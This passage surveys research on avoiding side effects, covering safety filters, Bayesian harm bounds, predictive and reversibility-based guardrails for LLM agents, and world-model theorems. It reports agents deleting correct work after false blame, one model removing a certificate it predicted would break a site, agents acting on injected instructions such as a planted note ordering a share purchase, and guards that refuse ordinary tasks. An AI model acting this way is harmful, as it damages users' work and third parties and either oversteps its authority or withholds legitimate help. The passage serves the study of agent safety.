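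A world model can leave out information that its sensors capture, so a better sensor isn't always enough. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze with one movable block that was plainly visible in the camera images. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state classified both scenes in every pair the same way. The world model had learned to predict its own next latent state, which it could do well without recording where the block was.

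Mootz and colleagues then trained a separate encoder only on labels for safe and unsafe actions, and the filter using it distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs. Adding the same labels to the world model's training raised the figure only from 0% to 10%.

| | World model's latent state | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 2.9% |
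| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |

Both filters had a conformal guarantee that they would accept a hazardous action with a probability of at most 2%, and both came close to that rate. But an average over all hazards can hide a high error rate on one of them, and the filter that couldn't detect the block accepted 15% of the collisions involving it. That filter also refused almost twice as many safe actions, because it couldn't reject dangerous scenes without also rejecting safe ones that looked the same. Similarly, a model trained only to predict may leave out the vase that a side-effect penalty is meant to protect. Human labels for the hazard in question fixed the problem here.

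Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, consider the same gap from the point of view of the person who sets the goal. They write about symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions using a model made of explicit facts, such as "the door is open". Traditionally, one expert wrote both the model and the goal, so the model contained little beyond what the goal was about. With a learned model, these jobs come apart, and Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which the goal may then leave something out:

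- The person doesn't realise that a side effect is possible.
- They misunderstand what the model's terms refer to, for example how little an object must be to count as "small".
- They don't know all the terms in the model, so they can't state everything they want.
- The model has no term for the side effect.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the person relies on this.
- They expect the program to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

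The same large, general-purpose models may also help, because they may contain facts about vases or oil spills that the person never thought to mention. A planner can check whether its plan changes those facts. In one example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The stated goal mentions only the factory. Because the model records which squares are oily and what oil does, a planner can count how many of the animals' goals each route would make unreachable, and it finds that cleaning a few squares is worthwhile. A simpler planner could minimise the number of facts that change, but then someone must again decide which facts to count.

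This position paper uses a hand-written oil-spill model. Whether learned models will contain such facts is an empirical question, and the maze experiment suggests that they may not unless somebody trains them to. Klassen and colleagues call for roughly this kind of training, using learning methods that record more of an action's effects than the current objective requires.

### Bounding harm when several models fit

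An agent could consider every model that fits the data instead of trusting one learned model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one of these models is correct, but nobody knows which. Following the majority could mean ignoring the correct model's estimate of harm. If the agent instead uses the highest estimate from any model, it can never underestimate the true risk. But that estimate could come from an absurd model, so Bengio and colleagues weight each model by how well it explains the data.

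The method starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it with the observations D to get a posterior, P(τ | D). Harm is a yes-or-no event H, which a designer could define in any of the ways described earlier. For a proposed action x, each theory gives a probability of harm, P(H | x, τ). Suppose three theories started with equal priors and now have the following values.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
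|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The average prediction is the sum of the products, about 0.08. An agent that accepts risks of up to 10% would go ahead, although theory C predicts almost certain harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove two main bounds. One applies when the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. It equals the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product, which here is C's 0.9. After enough data, the bound is never below the true probability, because the posterior of the correct theory approaches 1.

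An agent that learns as it acts doesn't get independent samples. For this case, they rank the theories by posterior and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. They prove that if

α < δ · P(true theory)

where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set at every step. The highest probability of harm in the set is then an upper bound on the true one. In the example, C's share is 0.05, so α = 0.1 would drop it and give a bound of only 0.10. But for 90% confidence (δ = 0.1) with a prior of 1/3, α must be below 0.033. C then stays in, the bound is 0.9 and the agent refuses the action.

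The required caution grows quickly with the number of theories. Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on an agent choosing among ten options, with 1,024 equally likely theories about their rewards. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the run. For 90% confidence, α would have to be below about 0.0001. When α was close to zero, the agent rejected almost every option, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. It often caused explosions when α was close to 1. At values in between, it did about as well as an agent that used the average prediction, so in this test the more elaborate rule had no clear advantage at the settings where the agent was useful.

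The proofs assume that the list of theories includes the correct one, with a prior above zero, and that the agent can calculate the posteriors. Neither assumption is close to true for a real household. Neural networks could approximate the calculation, but Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent might then learn to exploit the approximation's errors. They also leave producing data about harm and limiting the agent's overcaution to future work.

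Even so, the bound for dependent data can remain valid when the data are confounded. In the example of the cart and the vases, under one theory driving fast really is safer and topples 5.8% of vases. Under another, the drivers slowed down for light vases, so always driving fast would topple 21%. Both theories fit the recordings perfectly, so their relative probability never changes. Suppose the priors are 0.9 and 0.1, and the theory about the drivers is correct. Multiplying each prior by the predicted share of toppled vases gives 0.052 and 0.021, so the rule for independent samples selects the wrong theory and gives 5.8%, however many recordings there are. The proof behind that rule assumes that no two theories make identical predictions about the data. The bound for dependent data doesn't need this assumption. With α below 0.01, it keeps both theories and gives 21%, provided that someone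 included the theory about the drivers among the candidates.

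## Predicting and limiting side effects in software agents

Language-model agents now delete files, send messages and make payments for their users. The effects of their actions are in some ways easier to predict than those of a robot in a kitchen. Language models are trained on a lot of text about what happens when someone reinstalls a program or cancels a booking, so they can serve as world models without needing recordings of accidents. Engineers can also copy a database, try an action on the copy and see what changes, but they can't do the same with the person who receives an email.

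### How a predictive guardrail works

A guardrail is a separate program that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Most judge an action only by how it looks at the moment, which is enough to stop a click on a phishing link. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an action that such a check would probably allow. To get a Python project running, an agent changes the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project then runs, but other services that relied on the old version break, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

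Their own guardrail, also called SafePred, would handle this case as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a language model turns the owner's safety documents into a list of rules and adds a general rule against drifting away from the task.
2. The agent proposes an action, here changing the system's Python.
3. A second language model serves as the world model. It receives the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's recent steps and its plan. It describes what the screen will show next and how the action may affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an obstacle that nobody can remove.
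4. The same model lists the rules that this outcome would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score r(a).
5. If r(a) is no higher than a threshold τ, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the agent receives the forecast and the reasons, revises its plan and proposes something else, such as a separate Python environment for the project.

The world model predicts the long-term outcome directly, without simulating each later step. Chen and colleagues chose this approach because they consider step-by-step simulations unreliable when websites change or attackers interfere.

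Like the safety filters for robots, SafePred has no baseline and protects only against harms that someone has listed, because a harm that no rule covers adds nothing to the score.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) uses a similar design for agents that operate phones. A first check rejects openly harmful requests, and a second predicts the result of each tap. The second check matters more, because in 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks in the main test, the request looked harmless. In one, the user asked the agent to open a notes app, where a planted message contained an instruction to buy 100 shares. For each tap, SeerGuard's model receives a screenshot and produces a description of the next screen, a label of "safe" or "unsafe", and a short reason. It predicts words instead of pixels because safety usually depends on events such as a payment going through, and rarely on the screen's appearance.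 After an "unsafe" label, the agent abandons the whole task, whereas SafePred lets it try another way.

### What the guardrails prevented and what they cost

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. WASP contains web pages with hidden hostile instructions, and OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the danger comes from such instructions or from the agent's own mistakes. The agent ran on GPT-4o and the world model on Qwen3-Max. HarmonyGuard, the main competing method, also gives the agent feedback but does not forecast.

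| Guardrail | OS-Harm: rules followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: rules followed | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These improvements are large but provide little evidence about delayed harm, which was the reason for forecasting. On the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, the unguarded agent already followed the rules 93.2% of the time. SafePred and a plain safety prompt each raised that to 100%, but with the prompt alone the agent completed almost none of these tasks. In a separate test of labelling single steps on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. The replanning may therefore account for more of the improvement than the forecasts do.

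Yu and colleagues used 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Their risk-cost score is

αH + (1 − α)L

where H is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed and L is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused. At α = 0.8, SeerGuard cut the score of an agent based on Qwen3-VL from 0.347 to 0.135. A matching safety-utility score, which rewards refusing high-risk tasks and completing low-risk ones, rose from 0.191 to 0.596.

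Both scores give high-risk tasks four times the weight of low-risk ones, which hides much of the drawback. Yu and colleagues also published the scores at other weights, which let readers calculate the underlying rates.

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 1% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 with SeerGuard | 13% | 22% | 65% |
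| Gemini 3.1 | 46% | 0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 with SeerGuard | 16% | 26% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL with SeerGuard | 13% | 17% | 34% |

SeerGuard stopped about two thirds of the dangerous completions, but the two stronger agents also lost about a quarter of the ordinary tasks. One training example suggests why. The task is to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and pressing the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" because of an unauthorised payment. But the user asked for the shirt, so the payment is a necessary part of the task rather than an avoidable side effect. Errors in the forecasts probably contribute too. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, SeerGuard's model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for people and 50% for guessing.

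### How much the forecasts contribute

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how much influence the forecasts had. In the first setting, the agent got no forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast but was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate checked every eligible action and sent back those with a bad forecast. The table shows results for office-style digital work. Each cell gives two scores out of 100, the first for how well the agent kept to its limits on tools, files and information, and the second for task completion.

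| Agent | No forecasts | Optional forecasts | Compulsory gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional forecasts made two of the four agents less safe. The agents consulted them in at most 47% of tasks. After consulting a forecast, they nearly always changed their next action, but the change replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of cases. The compulsory gate improved safety for all four agents in the office tasks, so the warning in the paper's title is fair but shouldn't be read as a case against gates. In simulated household tasks, however, the gate clearly raised the rate of confirmed safe success for one agent and lowered it for the other three.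 It also multiplied the text the models had to process by 6.3 in the office tasks and 3.2 in the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately. They gave seven models recorded runs, stopped each run at some action, and asked whether that action or a particular later one would break a rule. The later action was up to five steps ahead in the office tasks and up to two in the household tasks. Overall accuracy often fell little at longer range, mainly because most actions are harmless. If 10 of 100 actions break a rule, a model that catches only three of them and raises no false alarms is still 93% accurate. The share of harmful actions caught fell sharply after the first step for several models, but recovered at later steps for some.

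The test is hard because the forecaster must predict both the agent's next actions and their consequences, and a warning that identifies the right harm one step too early counts as a mistake. Still, neither predicting one step at a time nor predicting the later step directly solved the problem. Robot world models similarly lose accuracy over long forecasts.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the forecasts that the gate returned to Qwen3.5-27B.

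| Feedback from the gate | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Forecast reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

They conclude that agents don't make faithful use of what the forecasts contain. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. With the unrelated text, the gate kept its original verdict on each action, so it could still block the same things, and the agent lost only the advice on how to do better. With the forecasts reversed, the agent got so little done that it had few chances to break a rule. The sandbox result is harder to explain another way, because safety did not improve even when the observed effect of an action replaced the forecast of its immediate effect. Better one-step forecasts would probably not have helped this agent much.

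### Whether an action can be undone

A designer who doesn't trust forecasts can sort actions by whether anyone could reverse them. This is a rough form of the reachability measures, applied to tools instead of states. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes in *Can You Undo It?*.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Searching a database | Act freely |
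| R1 | Exact restoration possible | Saving a version of some code | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Acceptable repair at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4 | No recovery | Sending content to outsiders | Never act alone |

R1 requires that someone has a full record of the earlier state, that the agent's owner can restore it without help, and that no outsider has seen or used the changed version. The last condition explains why deleting a message doesn't undo sending it. Kovalenko and Redchych, who sorted tools by effect in the experiment with small office assistants, likewise class sending an email as destructive. Although it only adds a message to the mailbox, the recipients have read it. They also record whether repeating an action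 does further harm. Moving a meeting to Friday twice leaves the same calendar as moving it once, but an agent that retries after an unclear error can send the same email twice.

Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show how much a class depends on circumstances. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then added a paragraph elsewhere in it. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. An agent with a starting-state baseline would make the same mistake. A merge that compared all three versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, a person had to decide. In another experiment, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none recovered a draft from a rich-text editor.

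Choosing the right class also depends on the agent knowing whether its surroundings are real. Suppose testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a set-up mistake has connected it to the internet. The agent discounts the signs that its surroundings are real and uploads a harmful program to a public software library. In a simulation, a reset would remove the program before it reached anyone. On the real internet, strangers may already have installed it, so the agent has misjudged what its upload affects.

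Waghmare and Sufi have labelled 536 tools by their side effects. About 62% have no outside effect, and 115 of the remaining 203 have irreversible effects. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools' effects as harder to undo than first labelled.

The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a guard based on the classes would have stopped to ask the user. Once an agent has read any data, this guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The recordings included 29 successful attacks that they could trace to one action. The guard would have asked before all 29, while a rule that asked before every write would have caught 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 only because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

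In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, only slightly more often than the simple rule. But of the 770 runs in which the agent had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. Users who have to approve that many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the question to the user with an automatic veto. For every tool that changes something, an expert writes down how one could reverse it and gives the entry a confidence weight w between 0 and 1. Each step then gets a score:

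- **Exact reversal:** w. If the reversal works only under some condition, the score is 0 whenever the condition doesn't hold.
- **Partial compensation:** w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ stands for what is lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- **No reversal, or effects outside the system:** 0.

An action with several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the guardrail blocks any action that scores below 0.80. With w = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.1, a booking cancellable for a fee scores 0.855 and goes ahead. If the action also includes an irreversible step, it scores 0.

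Kang and colleagues tried this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in the shop one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The guardrail had repeatedly blocked it from returning or exchanging delivered goods, which customers may well have asked for.

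The airline gains don't show that judging reversibility helped either. One version of the guardrail recognised only exact reversals, which the airline's tools didn't offer, so it vetoed nearly every change. It gained 0.087 over no guardrail, while the full version gained 0.080 in the same series of tests. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm and that they have yet to show an advantage over blocking almost everything.

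### Gates on irreversible actions

Stronger evidence for gates comes from a test in which the right response is to leave existing work alone. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 365 tasks in which someone wrongly blames finished, correct work for a later fault. In one, a manager says a website's security certificate is causing errors. The agent can't see the provider's dashboard, which has the facts needed to settle the matter, so it should keep the certificate and ask. The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, here 60 secure connections to the site, and counting how many failed.

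Across 14 models, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% to 60.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol detected that no replacement certificate existed and correctly predicted that removing the old one would take the site off secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway. Zhao and colleagues similarly found agents whose actions did not depend on what their forecasts contained.

Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on two of the models, each running in four different agent programs.

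| Safeguard | Runs with damaged work | Acceptance of blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.89% | 37.57 |
| Written rule | 13.15% | 16.32 |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% | 21.62 |
| Gate that switches on at warning signs | 10.82% | 17.09 |

The written rule prohibited the agent from deleting or reversing verified work without new, verifiable evidence. The first gate enforced this rule by blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time, and it cut damage by about 72%. The last gate acted only when the recent conversation already looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence.

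The written rule alone cut damage by 69%, so enforcement added less than one might expect. The gate's advantage is that it can stop an agent that has already accepted the blame. The experiment did not measure how often the gates would block a necessary repair. Every accusation in it was false, so a gate that blocked all deletions would have scored perfectly.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that such a gate would fail. It has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair, while the other contains a single change that gives it a reason to stop, such as two records that contradict each other. The agent must get both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models got both tasks right in 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%.

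A common failure was to act before noticing a reason to stop. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, agents cancelled before discovering that no suitable seat was available, which left the traveller without a flight. Requiring confirmation for irreversible actions might not have helped, because the user had asked for the cancellation and would probably have confirmed it. The agents needed to check that they could rebook before they cancelled.

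### Harm to people who are not present

A user's confirmation also does little to protect anyone else. *The Helpful Agent Problem*, the favour experiment mentioned earlier, deals with such cases. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each can edit only its own team's files. Changes to another team's files are supposed to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer stops answering. The agent that owns a file can then make the change for its colleague without breaking any access rule. In a trap task, the obvious version of that change breaks an absent team's service, while a more careful version works for everyone. For instance, the agent could raise the page-size limit for the whole repository, which changes every service, or add a separate limit for its colleague's service.

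To decide whether a favour did harm, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein reverse only that favour and rerun the absent team's tests. If the failures disappear, the favour caused them. Most methods for the physical world can only estimate this counterfactual, but anyone can compute it in a code repository.

They tried three ways of reducing the harm, each on 200 trap tasks. The first was a penalty on the agents' scores for harming the absent team. In the other two, agents received an automatic report after each task on what had broken. One version of the report listed all the recently edited files, and the other identified the exact edit responsible. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

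| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Tasks with a harmful favour | Tasks with a safe favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Report listing edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21.0% | 61.5% |
| Report naming the responsible edit | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18.0% | 69.0% |

The penalty halved the number of tasks with a harmful favour. Granting fewer favours without choosing them better would have reduced harm only from 34% to about 31%, so most of the improvement came from safer choices. But the penalty also discouraged some harmless help. In one task, an agent without the penalty safely extended how long a single service kept its records. With the penalty, it endorsed the same change but didn't make it, and left its colleague asking the absent reviewer for approval. Naming the responsible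 edit prevented about as much harm as the penalty, while agents granted more favours than they did with no safeguard.

A stricter rule, tested on a mix of trap and harmless tasks, required agents to edit only what their own task needed. Under this rule, agents did no favours, and those that had needed help completed none of their tasks.

Both the penalty and the reports relied on tests that the absent team had written. The reports arrived only after something had broken. That is acceptable in a repository where anyone can reverse an edit, but not for a payment or an email.

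## Whether one model of harm works across goals

In a shared code repository, the absent team's tests show what counts as harm whatever task an agent is working on. Few other settings come with such tests. Elsewhere, a designer who wants one rule for every task relies on some or all of these claims:

- **The dynamics carry over:** a model of what actions do stays correct when the agent gets a new goal.
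- **The definition carries over:** what counted as harm under the old goal still counts as harm under the new one.
- **The trained component carries over:** a safety network trained on one task still works on another without retraining.

The same effect can be harmful under one goal and not under another. For example, a vase breaks the same way whether a robot is fetching coffee or collecting material for a mosaic, but the owner minds only if the robot was fetching coffee.

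### What a capable agent must know about its surroundings

A correct model of effects carries over to new goals almost by definition, because changing an agent's goal doesn't change what a given action causes. It is less clear whether a capable agent must have learned such a model, and whether the model would include the things the agent might damage.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent has to know to cope with changes in its surroundings. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, so she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

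"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent acts optimally after every change of a certain kind, one can reconstruct a causal model from its decisions alone. The changes include setting a variable to a fixed value, shifting it by a fixed amount, and choosing between such changes at random. Suppose an agent earns a reward for correctly predicting whether a vase is broken. Someone tells it that a visitor will smash the vase with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The agent predicts "whole" when q is small and switches to "broken" at q = 0.375, where the two outcomes must be equally likely. If p is the chance that the vase was already broken, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2. Repeating this with other variables reveals the causal graph and its probabilities, except in a few finely balanced cases. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate,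 and its error grows in proportion to the reward the agent loses when that loss is small.

They also proved that the dynamics carry over, in the sense that anyone with the causal model can work out a good policy for any other goal defined on the same variables.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence anything its reward depends on, which suits forecasts and diagnoses better than robots. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) cites an extension to tasks where the decision does have such an influence. A more serious problem for side effects is that the reconstructed model covers only variables that affect the agent's utility. The vase on the robot's path doesn't affect the robot's reward, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the robot knows vases break.

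Richens and Everitt suggest that sufficiently capable agents must have causal models good enough to support formal definitions of harm. This goes further than the proof, which recovers only the answers to questions about interventions. Those answers aren't enough to determine counterfactual harm, as the example of the two hospitals showed.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the surroundings fixed and varied the goal instead. Their agent receives goals made of up to n steps in a required order, such as reaching the kitchen and then picking up a cup, or a choice between two such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They proved that one can then recover each transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

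√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent pairs of incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, the agent might have to push a block n times and choose between "the block tips over at most k times" and "the block tips over more than k times". The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how likely the block is to tip.

For an optimal agent (δ = 0) with n = 51, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most 0.10. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is 0.02, so the recovered model could give the event a probability of zero. Reducing that limit to 0.005 would take goals of about 800 steps. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned about rare accidents. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned any transition probabilities.

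In a test with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The proof also assumes that the agent observes everything and can get from any state to any other. The second assumption rules out irreversible damage, such as a broken vase that nobody can mend, which reachability measures were designed to prevent. The theorem shows only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Still, the method needs no access to the agent's internals, so a designer could in principle extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check that agent's plans for side effects.

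An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new surroundings. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together when the agent presses a switch. To reach any goal involving them, the agent needs to know only that both will come on. If someone changes the surroundings by removing the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the lamp's circuit powers the fan.

In both of these papers, the agent knows its goal and its environment. Yamin and colleagues studied agents that must infer their environment from experience. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them. Suppose the agent always reaches that situation, a wrong choice there adds at least 0.5 to its loss, and its total loss in each environment is at most 0.05. Ignoring discounting, the distributions of its memory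 contents in the two environments must then differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The test used a corridor that ends in a fork, where the controls for "up" and "down" are sometimes swapped. An agent without memory reached the correct end in only 19% of runs, although always picking one direction would have succeeded half the time. An agent that could see its last few positions and actions succeeded in 88%. When agents with memory first reached the fork, their internal states contained no information about whether the controls were swapped. After they had tried one arm and come back, a simple classifier could identify from those states whether the controls were swapped, with at least 97% accuracy.

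The result only requires agents to remember differences that matter for their goals. A robot that works in one house with glass vases and another with plastic ones needs to remember which house it is in only if some goal depends on it. The second theorem shows that memory can support a model of what each action does, provided the agent can also evaluate extra goals that test the model's predictions. Someone would have to include goals about vases to be confident that the model covers vases.

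### Reusing a trained safety component

The AUP experiments in SafeLife applied one training recipe to several tasks. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried to reuse a trained network in the same test worlds. They trained a "safe agent" with no task, whose only reward came from SafeLife's step-by-step signal for side effects. A second agent then learned the task by minimising

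L + β · D(π_task, π_safe)

where L is its ordinary training loss and D measures how much the two agents' action probabilities differ. The task agent therefore has to balance its own reward against acting like the safe agent. Because the safe agent never learned a task, Miret and colleagues could freeze it and use it to train agents for other tasks.

They used SafeLife's removal and building tasks, each in static and changing levels. For the changing levels, they deliberately chose the less similar safe agent as the guide, so a safe agent trained to remove cells in static levels guided an agent that built patterns, and one trained to build patterns in static levels guided an agent that removed cells.

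| Level type | Reused safe agent compared with a newly trained one | Comparison with a direct penalty on side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cells, static | About equal | Slightly better task performance, slightly more side effects |
| Building, static | About equal | Generally equal |
| Removing cells, changing | About equal | Learned the task, while the penalised agent did very little |
| Building, changing | Slower to finish and slightly worse at the task | About equal |

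These results are encouraging, but the evaluation tends to inflate every method's results. The experimenters repeatedly tested each agent on 100 levels, kept the version that finished fastest, and reported its results on those same levels. They also chose the settings they judged to show the best combinations of performance and safety. The distance D also penalizes the task agent for some harmless moves, because the safe agent has no reason to approach the exit or build anything.

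The experiment also kept the definition of harm fixed across tasks. SafeLife supplied the side-effect signal, and none of the tasks required the agent to cause the changes that this signal penalised. The experiment therefore shows that a trained component can carry over from one task to another when the definition of harm stays the same.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) give the agent information about danger and let it decide what to do. After each training run, they label every state with the number of actions the agent took before reaching an unsafe state. A network learns to predict a probability distribution over these numbers, which the agent receives as an extra input. Because the network learns from the behaviour of many past policies, its predictions should depend less on any one task.

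The network was first trained on a simulated robot that had to press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards, then frozen and given to a robot that had to reach a target position. The second robot learned faster and got its violations under control sooner than one without the network's predictions. But a robot whose network was trained from scratch on the new task eventually did better than the one with the frozen network. Fine-tuning the old network closed most of that gap and kept the early advantage in safety.

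Mani and colleagues attribute the gap to unsafe states being in different places in the two tasks. The tasks also differ in what counts as unsafe. In the first, pressing the wrong button is a violation, and which button is wrong depends on the instructions. A network trained on such labels mixes facts about the world with facts about the goal. It also predicts only a limited number of steps ahead, so it would classify a state as safe even if disaster were already unavoidable but many steps away.

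Both transfers stayed within one set of simulated worlds. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, concluded that existing impact measures still apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require observable states. He proposes limiting how many consecutive actions an agent may take without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. This rule needs no definition of harm, so it applies to any goal. But it assumes that developers have removed every action that is harmful by itself, which is hard for an agent that can send emails or delete files.

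### When a new goal turns damage into the purpose

If the owner of the vase asks the robot to break it into pieces for a mosaic, breaking it becomes the task instead of a side effect. A safety filter with "broken vase" in its failure set would block this. A penalty would allow it only if the reward for the mosaic was large enough, as with the eggs in the omelette. The robot can still use the same model of how vases break, but it needs a different judgement of whether breaking one is bad.

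The strongest case for keeping options open comes from situations like this, because a robot that leaves the vase alone today can still break it tomorrow. Turner and colleagues tested this idea in their 2022 paper. They had an agent pursue its stated goal for ten steps, then revealed the true goal. They scored the agent by adding the reward it had already earned for the true goal to the best return it could still get. They compared AUP with an ordinary agent in the crate and person worlds from the 2019 experiments.

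| True goal | AUP's advantage, crate world | AUP's advantage, person world |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite, which rewards the side effect | −2 | −20 |
| Average over 1,000 random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Median over the random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |

When the true goal was the opposite of the intended one, AUP lost only a little, and the loss came mainly from not having caused the side effect during the first ten steps. With random goals, AUP did better in 78% of cases in the crate world but in only 49% in the person world. Turner and colleagues are unsure why. One possible reason is that bumping into someone takes away few of the agent's own options, even if it matters a lot to the person.

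### Whether every option deserves the same weight

The 2022 theorem weights each option by how likely it is to matter under the designer's true goal. Someone has to supply those probabilities, so the theorem isn't value-neutral. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to specify, and they see existing methods as ways to get reasonable behaviour that doesn't depend much on them.

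The objection is that most options are worthless to people. Suppose a room contains a family's only photograph of a grandparent and a tray of gravel that the robot can arrange in 100 patterns. The robot can also irreversibly shred the photograph or throw out the gravel. The photograph is either whole or shredded, and the gravel is either in one of 100 patterns or thrown out, so there are 2 × 101 = 202 states.

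| Way of weighing the loss | Shredding the photograph | Throwing out the gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, all states equal | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| AUP, a random reward for each state | 0.005 | 0.33 |
| Share of later tasks that need the item | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The first row assumes γ_r = 1. The second gives the average fall in the best per-step reward the robot can still reach, when each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. With N states, the best reward averages N/(N + 1), so halving N changes it very little when N is large. The last row uses invented figures for what the family might want. Both neutral measures protect the gravel more than the photograph.

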